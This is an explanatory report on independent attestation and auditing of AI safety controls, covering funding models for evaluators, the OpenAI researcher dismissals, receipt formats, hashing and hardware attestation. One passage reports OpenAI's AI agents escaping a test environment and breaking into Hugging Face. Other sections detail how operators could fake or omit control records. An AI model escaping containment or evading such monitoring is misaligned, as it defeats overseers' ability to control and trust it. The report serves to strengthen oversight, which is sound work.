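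| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

The January 2026 paper described these costs as very uncertain. It considered only level 1 achievable immediately and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. Level 4 would combine hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs with staff interviews and inspections, which a provider that only checks records would not carry out.

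Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, a business in the AI insurance market. The paper discloses that two of its authors work for that company, and it calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services". The argument for insurers may still be right, but the AI Underwriting Company could profit from it.

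### AI evaluators in late 2026

Outside organisations that test frontier AI models can depend on a company without taking its money. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, reported on how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to CNBC (2026), METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for this work. METR had other funding, and that month it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

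METR still needs the companies' cooperation. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it acknowledged that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding may not get access to the next model.

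The companies also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power".

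In September 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it would fund their work directly because it was urgent. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The arrangement gives the evaluators unusual access, but they lack financial independence from Anthropic. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

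### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reason a pretext.

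OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also told the Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, and the researchers had described only their side, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

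The dispute still matters for independence because an outside evaluator needs employees to explain which records exist and what those records leave out. If those employees fear for their jobs, the evaluator will learn less, even if its own contract is good. An attestation provider that relies on the hospital's engineers to report gaps in the records would have the same problem.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. METR was to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures, cooling-off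 periods and a process for resolving disputes.

The access was narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. A researcher quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

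The four firms also have different jobs. Goodfire will help debug models during training, and its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work seems closer to consulting than to independent assessment, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

### Four ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company, but they do not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence. The alternatives they list include funding from insurers, regulator-run funds, industry levies, business customers, or a mixture of these. The table compares the usual arrangement with three of the alternatives.

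| Design | Who chooses the provider | Known or proposed cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pays | The operator | The market price, about $480 per audit in Gujarat's old system | The operator can take its business elsewhere |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | $10–50 million per leading AI company in one proposal | The companies may come to control the fund |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | No estimate; operators would probably pay through premiums | The insurer has its own interest in disputed claims |
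| Regulator assigns | The regulator | About $900 per audit in Gujarat's reformed system, plus back-checks | It needs a capable regulator |

Having the operator pay is the easiest arrangement to set up because it needs no new institution. The hospital could reduce the pressure on its provider by paying in advance and signing a multi-year contract that it cannot cancel if the provider refuses to attest. In 2008, the credit-rating agencies made a similar agreement with New York's attorney general to charge upfront for ratings. Advance payment prevents the hospital from withholding the current fee, but the provider may still worry about the next contract.

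**Pooled levy.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run a fund that would choose and pay assessors for AI companies. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They compare the total to the average audit fees of large American companies. Assessors would move to another company after a set period. A fund for hospitals could instead charge each member according to the number of notes its AI system drafts. Either fund would have a lot of power over providers, because a provider that lost the fund's approval might have no other customers. If the paying companies dominated the fund's board, they could jointly regain the influence each had given up.

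The hospital's insurer could pay the provider. The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk of a wrong dose, so it has a reason to want accurate records. But once a patient has been harmed, an insurer whose policy requires a working filter may save money if the records show that the filter was off. An insurer also has a stake in the hospital's performance, so a provider it hires might count as a second party in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. Koivula and Tlaie say that the risks from general-purpose AI may be too widespread for insurers to handle in the usual way, and that clear liability laws would be necessary.

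**The regulator assigns the provider.** This design is the closest to the Gujarat reform and the only alternative with experimental evidence behind it. The auditors' fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, though much of the difference covered work that auditors had previously skipped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the total cost at $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefits at $7,300. The benefits are specific to pollution, so they can't be used to estimate what a hospital's patients would gain. The researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves, so a permanent scheme would still need a levy or public funds.

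Assigning attestation providers could also be more disruptive than assigning pollution auditors. A new auditor can arrive with a sampling kit, while a new provider has to connect to the hospital's software and test the connection before checking any records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where each new relationship has a high starting cost.

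## What the provider does, from evidence to signed entry

The hospital has to connect its software to a new provider's before the provider can check any records, and how they set up that connection limits what the provider can later vouch for. This section follows one note through the procedure, starting when the hospital's AI service drafts it at 10:20 on a June morning.

### What OVERT asks of the provider

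OVERT requires the attestation provider to verify the proof that the operator's controls produce when they run. The provider must be independent of the operator. It must also work without access to protected content, because only hashes and signed records may leave the operator's environment.

Glacis' patent policy requires each deployment to use exactly one registered protocol profile, which fixes details such as the record format and the signature method. A self-declared profile cannot support a claim to OVERT's two upper levels. Glacis' *OVERT 1.0* deliberately does not prescribe the model, the policy language or the software that enforces the policy, so a provider can follow the standard and still countersign records of a poor filter.

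These summaries don't specify a maximum response time, retention period or succession plan for a provider. Glacis' documentation of its earlier service describes the procedure in more detail, but it predates OVERT and isn't evidence of what the standard requires.

### Enrolling the measuring point

The *measuring point* is the software in the hospital's own systems that observes the filter and writes the decision record. When the hospital enrols its measuring point, the software generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The provider registers the public key under the hospital's name and rejects any record signed with a key it has not registered.

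The two also need to agree on what the measuring point covers. Glacis' *AI Vendor Runtime Evidence Checklist* (2026) tells buyers of healthcare AI to get a written statement of which traffic and kinds of action the evidence includes and excludes. Without one, the hospital could enrol the drafting service in its outpatient clinic, leave out the one in its emergency department, and truthfully report that every enrolled draft had a record.

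A registered key does not identify the program that uses it. In Glacis' earlier service, the measuring point gets its hourly token by presenting its own identifier, the hospital's identifier and a password for software. A hospital engineer who had that password and the private key could run a different program that always writes "filter ran". To catch the substitution, the provider would need hardware evidence of which program is running.

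### Hashing and signing the note

At 10:20 the measuring point hashes the input, the draft and the policy in force. The policy hash lets the lawyer check later that the 14 rules in the record are the same 14 that the hospital hands over, rather than a weaker set.

That hash is useful only if it matches the policy the filter applied. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that computes the hash from the same text it evaluates, so a caller cannot attach the name of a strict policy to a lenient one. An operator could still do this by replacing the whole program.

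The hospital and the provider also have to work from identical bytes. Software can write the same number as 1 or 1.0, and can write "é" as itself or as a six-character code, and each choice gives a different hash. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an early IETF draft, therefore prescribes one exact layout. Verifiers must also reject a record in which the same field name appears twice, because programs disagree about which value counts. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), another early draft, includes a test with accented letters to catch software that encodes them incorrectly. The provider can't tell a formatting mistake from tampering, because the signature fails either way, so an accent in a patient's name could lead it to refuse a genuine record.

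The measuring point then adds a sequence number and the hash of the previous record, signs everything with the operator's key, and sends the record to the provider.

### The provider's checks

Glacis' earlier service applies its checks in a fixed order and returns a specific error code when one fails. The table lists five of these checks and, for each, a dishonest record that would pass it.

| Check | The provider refuses if | What still passes |
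|---|---|---|
| Format | A field is missing or malformed | A well-formed record of a check that never happened |
| Freshness | The record belongs to an hour that has ended or does not exist | A false time within the current hour |
| Identity | The signature does not match a key registered to the hospital | A false statement signed with the right key |
| Token | The provider did not issue the token for this hour | A genuine token in the hands of a substituted program |
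| Sequence | The number is not higher than the last one | A record that follows a skipped number |

Records often contain the public key needed to check them, but a signature that matches this key proves little, because a forger can insert a different public key and sign with the matching private key. Chueayen requires the verifier to compare the key in the record with one it obtained separately, which for the provider is the key from enrolment.

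The service also refuses records that arrive too quickly, whether or not they are genuine. The hospital's software can use the error codes to choose the right response. It can fetch a new token when the old one has expired, but it should alert a person when a sequence number is repeated.

### Countersignature, log entry and proof

If the record for the 10:20 note passes, the provider countersigns it, adds the time from its own clock and submits it to the log. The log returns a log receipt, which the provider passes to the hospital. The log receipt proves registration but does not by itself rule out a split view, as the IETF draft on AI-agent action receipts explains.

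Glacis' earlier service appends the record to its log, stores it, and returns the record's position in the log, a timestamp and a proof that the log includes it. The sample response has no signature from the provider, so a hospital that kept only this response would struggle to prove who sent it. The sample record in OVERT 1.1 has a countersignature.

Some services publish in batches to reduce the cost. ArkForge, a company that certifies AI agents' calls to other software, groups proofs into batches of up to 100 or ten minutes' worth. It gets an outside timestamp for each batch and enters the batch in a public log. Until then, ArkForge is the only outside party with a record of the call.

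The hospital's software should check the log receipt when it arrives and keep it with the draft. If the hospital waits until a lawsuit to check, it may discover that the provider signed the record but never logged it.

The amount of evidence in an entry can also vary. Glacis' earlier service has a basic record, which covers the request to the model, and a fuller one, which also covers the response and the filter's scores. In the documentation's sample settings, every request to one model gets the fuller record, but only one in 100 requests to other models does. At the one-in-100 rate, there would be a 99% chance that the provider had no hash of the draft with the wrong dose.

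### The OVERT 1.1 specimen, field by field

Glacis' *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026) contains the specimen record for a note-drafting service. Some of the field names are self-explanatory, but readers can only make a reasonable guess at what the others mean.

| Fields | Content in the specimen | What a provider could check from the record alone |
|---|---|---|
| `receipt_version`, `overt_version`, `methodology_version` | 2.0, 1.1.0 and 1.0.0 | Whether it supports these versions |
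| `id`, `timestamp` | An identifier; 11 June 2026, 09:14:02 UTC | Whether the identifier is new and the time plausible |
| `demonstration_note` | A label for demonstration data | Nothing about a real patient |
| `organization_id`, `deployment_id`, `workflow` | An example health organisation and its note-drafting service | Whether they match the enrolment |
| `model`, `provider` | A Claude model and its supplier, Anthropic | Only that the operator named them |
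| `input_hash`, `output_hash` | Two shortened hashes | Their length and format |
| `binary_hash` | A hash, apparently of the running program | Whether it matches an approved version |
| `network_state_hash`, `context_window_hash` | Hashes, apparently of the network settings and of the text given to the model | Their length and format |
| `epoch_token` | A 13-digit number | Whether it is current |
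| `composite_hash` | A hash, apparently of the other signals combined | Whether it matches them, if the formula is public |
| `guardrail_action`, `rules_evaluated`, `rules_triggered` | "Allow", 14 and 0 | Whether the values are consistent |
| `nonconformity_score` | 0 | Whether it is in the permitted range |
| `policy_mode` | "Enforce" | Whether it matches the agreed mode |
| `phi_egress_check` | "Pass", for a check on health data leaving the system | Only that the operator reported a pass |
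| `operator_signature`, `operator_public_key` | A signature and its key | Whether the signature is valid and the key enrolled |
| `witness_signature`, `witness_public_key` | The provider's countersignature and its key | These come from the provider |
| `previous_receipt_hash`, `chain_position` | "Genesis" and 1 | Whether the record fits the sequence |

Vaara, the open-source tool for which Sirkkavaara wrote his record format, has a "shadow" policy mode that scores and records every action without blocking any. A filter in that mode could detect the wrong dose, record the detection, and still let the draft through.

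If the `epoch_token` is a count of milliseconds since 1970, the usual way for computers to store time, it falls exactly 24 hours before the record's timestamp. A provider following the one-hour rule in Glacis' earlier service would refuse this record. But the specimen is only a demonstration, and the field may work differently in version 1.1.

The specimen has one timestamp and doesn't show whether it came from the hospital's clock or the provider's. It also has no field named as a policy hash and no log receipt, so the lawyer would need to get the receipt separately. Glacis accepts a record only if the signature is valid, the hashes match, there is proof that the log includes the record, and the record contains no raw prompt or response text.

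### Why plain hashes can leak, and what a key adds

Sending a hash in place of a note keeps the note private only if nobody can guess what it says. Although nobody can run a hash function backwards, anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches. If the hospital hashes a nine-digit patient number, there are only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can try them all in minutes.

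A full clinical note is much harder to guess, unless most of it is already known. Someone who has a copy with the dose blacked out could insert each plausible dose, hash the result and see which hash matches. Chueayen warns that organisations must treat a request hash as potentially personal data.

A *keyed commitment* prevents this kind of guessing. The hospital combines the draft with a secret key using a standard function called HMAC:

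commitment = HMAC-SHA256(key, draft)

Without the key, an outsider cannot test a guess. As with a plain hash, the hospital cannot substitute another draft later.

Vaara uses such commitments, under a key that the operator holds, in the records it produces in OVERT 1.0's format. It is a second implementation of that format, alongside Glacis' own. The OVERT 1.1 specimen labels its values as hashes and does not indicate whether they are keyed.

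The lawyer now needs the hospital's key to check the draft, though. If the hospital used one key for all its records, disclosing it for this case would let the lawyer test guesses about every other patient. A fresh key for each record avoids that. Sirkkavaara suggests a similar remedy, adding a random value to the data before hashing it. Either way, the hospital has to store one more secret per note, and if it loses or destroys that secret, nobody can use the commitment to identify the draft. The contract should therefore treat a missing key like a missing record.

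Keyed commitments do not hide the rest of the record. The specimen's time, organisation and workflow are readable, and someone who knew when a patient saw the doctor could probably identify that patient's entry.

### What the countersignature vouches for

If the provider receives only hashes, metadata and signatures, its countersignature can vouch for these facts:

- Someone with the hospital's enrolled key signed exactly these bytes.
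- The provider had received them by the time it signed, according to its own clock.
- The record passed the provider's published checks.
- The record followed a particular earlier record in the sequence.

Anyone who later verifies the countersignature also learns that the record has not changed since the provider signed it. The filter's result remains the hospital's own statement. The provider cannot even tell whether a draft existed, because a random string of the right length looks just like a hash.

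Glacis goes further in its marketing, claiming that each record proves which control ran and what the outcome was. That would be true only if the measuring point reported accurately and nobody had altered it. Chueayen's draft is more careful and treats even the time in a record as only a value the signer chose.

Records can also omit the detail that matters. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), another early IETF draft, describes records that show a program read a database table, but not whether the gateway masked the protected columns before passing the data on. Similarly, the hospital's record could show that the filter returned "allow" without showing that the doctor received the same text the filter checked.

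A provider could see more by placing itself between the hospital and the AI model. ArkForge does this by relaying each call, hashing the exchange and signing the result with its own key, so it can vouch for what passed through its system. But the consultation would then pass through an outside company's computers, which OVERT's rule on protected content is meant to prevent. ArkForge would also miss any call that the hospital sent by another route, and it couldn't see a filter running on the hospital's own server.

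### Finding records that never arrived

The provider checks only the records it receives. As Zhao proved, no log can reveal an event that left no trace in it, so the provider needs other ways to detect missing records.

**Numbered records** need the fewest resources. Sirkkavaara's format gives each record a sequence number, starting at 0, and a signed running count. Suppose the hospital makes 400 records in a day and gives the lawyer all but number 212. The last record has a running count of 400, so the lawyer can see that one is missing, and the gap in the sequence numbers shows which one.

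If the hospital instead withholds the last 20 records, the remaining 380 look like a complete day. Sirkkavaara proposes a closing record that states the day's total, but the hospital can withhold that too. If an outside timestamping service signed the running count of 400 at 6 p.m., the hospital cannot claim that there were only 380. A provider that receives each record as the hospital makes it already has the count.

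Glacis' earlier service requires only that each sequence number be higher than the last. This stops the hospital from submitting an old record again but lets it skip from 211 to 213. To catch omissions, a provider has to accept only 212 after 211. But then one record lost on the network holds up all the later ones until the hospital sends it again.

**Periodic signals** show that the measuring point is still running when there are no drafts to record. Glacis calls its hourly token request a "heartbeat". If the hospital switches the measuring point off overnight, the provider will notice the missing requests. It would not notice a stop at 10:05 and a restart at 10:55 if the measuring point had a valid token for that hour. A signal every minute, containing the latest sequence number, would make such short stops easier to detect. It would still show only that the measuring point was on, not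 that the drafts were passing through it.

To find those drafts, the provider needs *reconciliation*, a comparison with a count that the hospital did not produce. Chueayen considers this necessary to rule out omissions. The count could come from the AI supplier's bill, if it lists individual calls, or from a network company's count of connections to the supplier. Neither will match the records perfectly. A failed call that the software repeats can appear twice on the bill but produce one draft, and engineers make test calls that involve no patient. The provider therefore has to allow some difference, and the hospital can hide omissions within it. An allowance of three drafts a day could hide up to about 90 omissions a month. If the hospital runs the AI model on its own servers, there may be no outside count at all.

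**Record before action** is the strictest approach. The hospital configures its patient-record system to reject any AI draft that lacks a countersignature, so a draft that bypasses the measuring point never gets filed. The rule has to run in the patient-record system, because a draft that bypassed the measuring point would also bypass any rule running there. Vaara offers an optional gateway of this kind, which refuses any call to a protected tool without a valid, short-lived permission tied to the record. A doctor could still paste in text from an unapproved AI tool, and the system would treat it as the doctor's own writing.

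### The cost of waiting for the record

Beshane measured the delay caused by saving a record before releasing a decision. If the software releases the draft first and saves the record afterwards, a power failure in between destroys the record but not the draft. If it saves the record first, it can't release each draft until the disk has finished writing.

In "buffered" mode, his prototype hands the record to the operating system, which may still be holding it in memory, and returns a signed confirmation that marks the record as not yet durable. In either of two "sync" modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the record is on disk before confirming it as durable. The caller can therefore tell from the confirmation whether the evidence should survive a crash.

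Beshane ran the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro computer with different numbers of parallel workers and different prompt sizes. Each combination had 20 runs of 1,000 measured requests. These are the results for four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Typical delay | 99% of requests finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
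| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Saved to disk (data sync) | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Saved to disk (full sync) | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower than buffering. Extra workers did not help, because the prototype writes one record at a time to keep the sequence free of gaps. The typical delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, most of it spent queueing. The confirmation also depends on the disk having saved the data when it reports that it has.

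This overhead is trivial for clinical notes. At 240 records a second, one computer could handle more than 20 million drafts a day, and no doctor would notice a 32-millisecond delay. The overhead would be a much bigger problem for a service that makes thousands of automated decisions a second.

The test covered only a simple text-matching policy and a disk in the same machine. Waiting for an outside provider would add a trip across the network and the provider's processing time, neither of which Beshane measured. Waiting for a public log could take longer still, perhaps ten minutes with ArkForge's batches, so the hospital would probably release the draft after the countersignature and collect the log receipt later.

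Beshane's prototype also has to handle failures partway through. If it cannot write a record, it stops accepting requests instead of skipping a number. If a caller repeats a request because the reply got lost, the prototype returns the original decision without creating a second record. It rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content. An attestation provider needs to make the same distinction, because if it rejected every repeated sequence number, it would refuse an honest hospital that was only asking for a lost reply.

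His earlier paper on the same system reported performance figures that its published prototype did not reproduce. He removed the cryptographic proof component, which was a dummy, and rebuilt the system around claims he could test. Readers should probably be cautious about performance figures for similar systems that nobody has reproduced.

### When the provider itself fails

The hospital depends on the provider for every draft, so during a provider outage it has to either stop the drafting service or let it continue without countersignatures. Stopping is tolerable for notes, because doctors can write their own, but stopping an AI system that watches for signs of sepsis could be dangerous.

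If the service continues, the measuring point can store its records and send them when the provider returns. Under the earlier rule, however, Glacis rejects records from an hour that has ended. A provider would need a separate procedure that accepts late records, marks them as late and does not timestamp them with the time the hospital claims. The hospital could also fake an outage by unplugging its own connection. To help relying parties spot this, the provider can publish when its service was down so that they can compare those times with the gaps in the hospital's records.

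**A stolen key** is more serious than an outage, because the thief can countersign false records and give them any date. Chueayen notes that a theft also casts doubt on older records, because no one can tell from the record alone whether a signature was made honestly last year or backdated by a thief yesterday. He suggests remedies outside the record, such as an append-only log or an independent witness.

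Suppose a thief copies the key on 3 June and the provider discovers the theft on 20 June. Records that outsiders had seen in the log before 3 June remain credible. The provider has to compare each signature on records from the following 17 days with its own stored copies. It also has to publish a *revocation*, a notice that people should stop trusting the key. The notice should give the dates of both the theft and its discovery. If the provider doesn't know when the theft happened, it may have to treat a longer period as doubtful.

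Revocation differs from the routine retirement of a key. Vaara can check old records whose signing key is no longer in use. It looks up the key in a copy of the signer's key list archived when the record was made, then checks that the signing date falls within the key's validity period and before any revocation. An outside timestamp can confirm that the record existed while the key was valid. Without one, the result depends on the date in the record, which someone with a stolen key could have faked, and the tool reports this.

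A signature can become less secure over time even if nobody steals the key. Chueayen warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge signatures made with Ed25519, the method used in his draft and in OVERT's specimen. Providers whose records must last for decades will need to timestamp them again under a newer method before such a computer exists.

If the provider becomes **insolvent**, the lawyer can still verify an old record, but only with copies of the record, the provider's public key and the log's proof. If the provider had the only copies and its servers go offline, the lawyer can only take the hospital's word for its records. Whoever buys the provider's assets could also use its private key to sign new records with old dates.

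Published plans give little detail on what happens to evidence when a hospital changes providers or its contract ends. One of the patent applications listed in Glacis' policy includes "IAP portability escrow" in its scope, which suggests a way to move a hospital's evidence between providers, but the policy does not explain how it would work. Under Glacis' checklist, buyers should get a written statement of how long the vendor keeps records, where it keeps them and what survives the end of the contract. They should also require verification keys that remain stable throughout the contract, although a patient may sue long after the contract ends.

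An orderly transfer would probably begin with outside witnesses signing a final checkpoint from the old provider's log. The old provider would hand over its records, public keys and revocation list, and then destroy its private keys. The successor would check the records against the final checkpoint and start signing with its own key. Its first entry for the hospital would include the last sequence number and hash from the old provider, so that the hospital could not drop records during the move. The successor could then vouch that it had received the old records intact, but not that the old provider had been right to sign them.

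## Checking the AI system through hardware evidence

If a hospital engineer replaces the measuring point with a program that always writes "filter ran", signed records alone cannot reveal it. To detect the replacement, the provider needs evidence that the hospital's staff cannot produce themselves, which some processors can supply.

These processors have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a feature that isolates running software from the machine's owner. Even an administrator with full control of the machine should be unable to read or alter the software's memory from outside. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) list versions from AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE.

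A TEE protects whatever software the hospital puts inside it, including the engineer's substitute. The provider therefore also has to find out which software is inside.

### From measurement to result

In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues break remote attestation down into messages between parties. Suppose the hospital runs its drafting service, filter and measuring point inside a TEE, and the attestation provider acts as the appraiser. One round would go like this:

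1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. Code fixed in the hardware measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the filter.
2. **Nonce.** The provider sends the machine a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. **Signed evidence.** The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a key that the hospital cannot extract.
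4. **Reference values.** The provider gets the expected measurements from whoever built the software. It also gets an *endorsement* from the chip maker, such as a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. **Appraisal.** The provider checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with the reference values under its own rules.
6. **Result.** The provider signs its finding, which can be a simple yes or no or a longer description of the machine.

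The nonce stops the hospital from replaying an old report made when the right filter was running. It shows that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurements in the report may date from the machine's last restart.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. One is a signed timestamp, but this needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. The other is an *epoch ID*, which a distributor sends to both sides at intervals. The hourly token in Glacis' earlier service works in much the same way.

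The provider doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure for every note. When the measuring point starts, it can create its signing key inside the TEE and have the hardware include a hash of the public key in the signed evidence. Spina and colleagues require this for the key that signs appraisal results. As long as the measured program never releases the private key, a valid signature on a note's record shows that this program made the record, and the engineer's substitute cannot forge that signature.

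### Identifying the model

A hash of the program may not identify the AI model, because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are usually in separate files. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes a small test of a way to tie a model and its output to the same signed evidence. The test used a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements. One of the chip's registers held a stand-in for the model's hash, and the signature also covered a nonce and a hash of the AI agent's recorded outcome. The test covered four cases:

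- With the expected model and a new nonce, the appraiser accepted the evidence.
- With a different model measurement, the signature was valid but the register did not match its reference value. The appraiser marked the evidence "contested".
- With old evidence and a new nonce, the appraiser marked the evidence "expired".
- With a forged outcome attached to genuine evidence, the signature check failed.

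The "contested" case is the most useful for the lawyer. The hospital's decision record could look perfect even though the hardware evidence showed that a different model was loaded. But the test shows only that the protocol works on an emulator, without a real model or chip. According to the paper, not every deployment measures its model.

The lawyer also can't check the draft by rerunning the model on the same consultation. Language models often choose words partly at random, and even with fixed settings, parallel processors can round numbers differently from one run to the next.

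### Passports and background checks

RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the *passport* pattern, the hospital's machine sends its evidence to an appraiser, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check* pattern, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to an appraiser, much as an employer contacts a job applicant's former employers.

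The background check makes it easier for the relying party to choose the appraiser, while a hospital that collects its own passport could look for a lenient one. But the background check can expose more information, because the raw evidence passes through the relying party and might reveal out-of-date firmware that an attacker could exploit. A passport can leave out such details, and the hospital can keep using it if the appraiser goes offline, although the result may be stale by the time someone reads it.

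The lawyer arrives in August, too late to check the machine as it was when it drafted a note in June. The lawyer therefore needs a result signed at the time and stored outside the hospital's control. The attestation provider's log entry could include that result. If someone also kept the raw evidence, the lawyer could ask a different appraiser to re-examine it.

### Who does the appraisal

RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles, so the hospital could appraise its own machine. The lawyer would then be relying on the hospital's word again, unless the appraiser first proved which software it was running. Birkholz and colleagues suggest such proof as a stronger safeguard for any appraiser.

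The cloud company could also appraise the evidence. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for which Amazon supplies both the cloud service and the protective hardware. Chip makers also run appraisal services, such as Nvidia's NRAS for graphics processors. A third party could use Veraison, an open-source appraisal program developed within the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium. Anyone can run Veraison, including the hospital, so its use doesn't show whether the appraiser is independent.

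| Appraiser | Example | What the lawyer must trust, besides the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The hospital runs Veraison | The hospital's reference values and its report of the result |
| Cloud company | Amazon, for Nitro Enclaves | The company that hosts the machine under examination |
| Chip maker | Nvidia's NRAS | The chip maker's online service |
| Third party | An attestation provider runs Veraison | The provider's independence, rules and key security |

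Spina and colleagues sort evidence by what stands between the chip and the relying party. In type A, there are only the chip maker's certificates. Type B adds a cloud company's service or credential, and type C adds a service run by the chip maker. The draft doesn't rank the types, but it requires operators to disclose the type of each piece of evidence.

Relying parties then choose a "provider trust stance", where the provider is the cloud company or another operating service. They can accept all three types, exclude some services, or accept only type A. In the draft, the strictest stance is the expected one for people who did not choose the cloud company, which would include the hospital's patients.

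That stance could be hard to maintain for AI. In the draft's example, a machine has type A evidence for its main processor and type C evidence for its graphics processor. A lawyer who accepted only type A would have no acceptable evidence about the graphics processor, which is probably where the model ran.

### Checks that continue after startup

A machine that passed its check in May could be running different software by June, so the MITRE draft calls for repeated checks. The companies Fr0ntierX and Invary helped write the draft. Version 0.9.6, from May 2026, defines three layers of evidence and is open for public comment.

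| Layer | What it checks | Examples of evidence | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | A genuine TEE with acceptable firmware | The chip's signed report, firmware versions, whether debugging is off | Pass or fail |
| Image | The intended software | Hashes and signatures of programs, a list of components | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Continued normal behaviour | Changes to the operating system, new processes, network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

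The draft recommends checking the runtime layer every 60 seconds by default. The whole machine loses its trusted status if any layer fails a check, or if the machine stops reporting for longer than a set limit, which the draft recommends setting at twice the normal interval. One suggested design releases the keys that decrypt the software's data only after the machine passes its checks, and withdraws them if it later fails. In the hospital, withdrawing the keys would stop the drafting service.

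Several controls are specific to AI. Model files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them all at startup would take too long, so the draft relies on a form of encryption that detects changes when the machine decrypts the weights. It also calls for:

- a publisher's signature on the model and its settings;
- a hash of the safety filter's rules and system prompts;
- a signed list of the outside data sources that the AI system may consult, with an alert or a block if it tries another.

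The hash of the filter's rules shows which rules the machine loaded. The lawyer would still need the decision record from the measured program to learn whether the filter applied those rules to a particular draft.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge gaps in both file measurements and behaviour monitoring. File measurements may miss scripts that a program fetches while running, as AI software often does. Behaviour monitoring won't detect an attacker who stays within the expected pattern. It can also miss an attack that changes only a value in memory, so someone who changed a "filter on" setting inside the running program might escape detection. The draft leaves a place for tools that detect shifts in a model's outputs, but does not yet define a format for their findings.

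The operator could also present good evidence from one machine while sending the user's traffic to another. To prevent this, the evidence has to include a fingerprint of the public key for the user's encrypted connection. Many large services use intermediary equipment that ends the user's connection and opens a new one, which breaks the link between the evidence and the connection. The draft says this affects most real deployments and describes partial remedies, such as a second encrypted channel that runs all the way to the TEE.

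### An appraiser inside the protected machine

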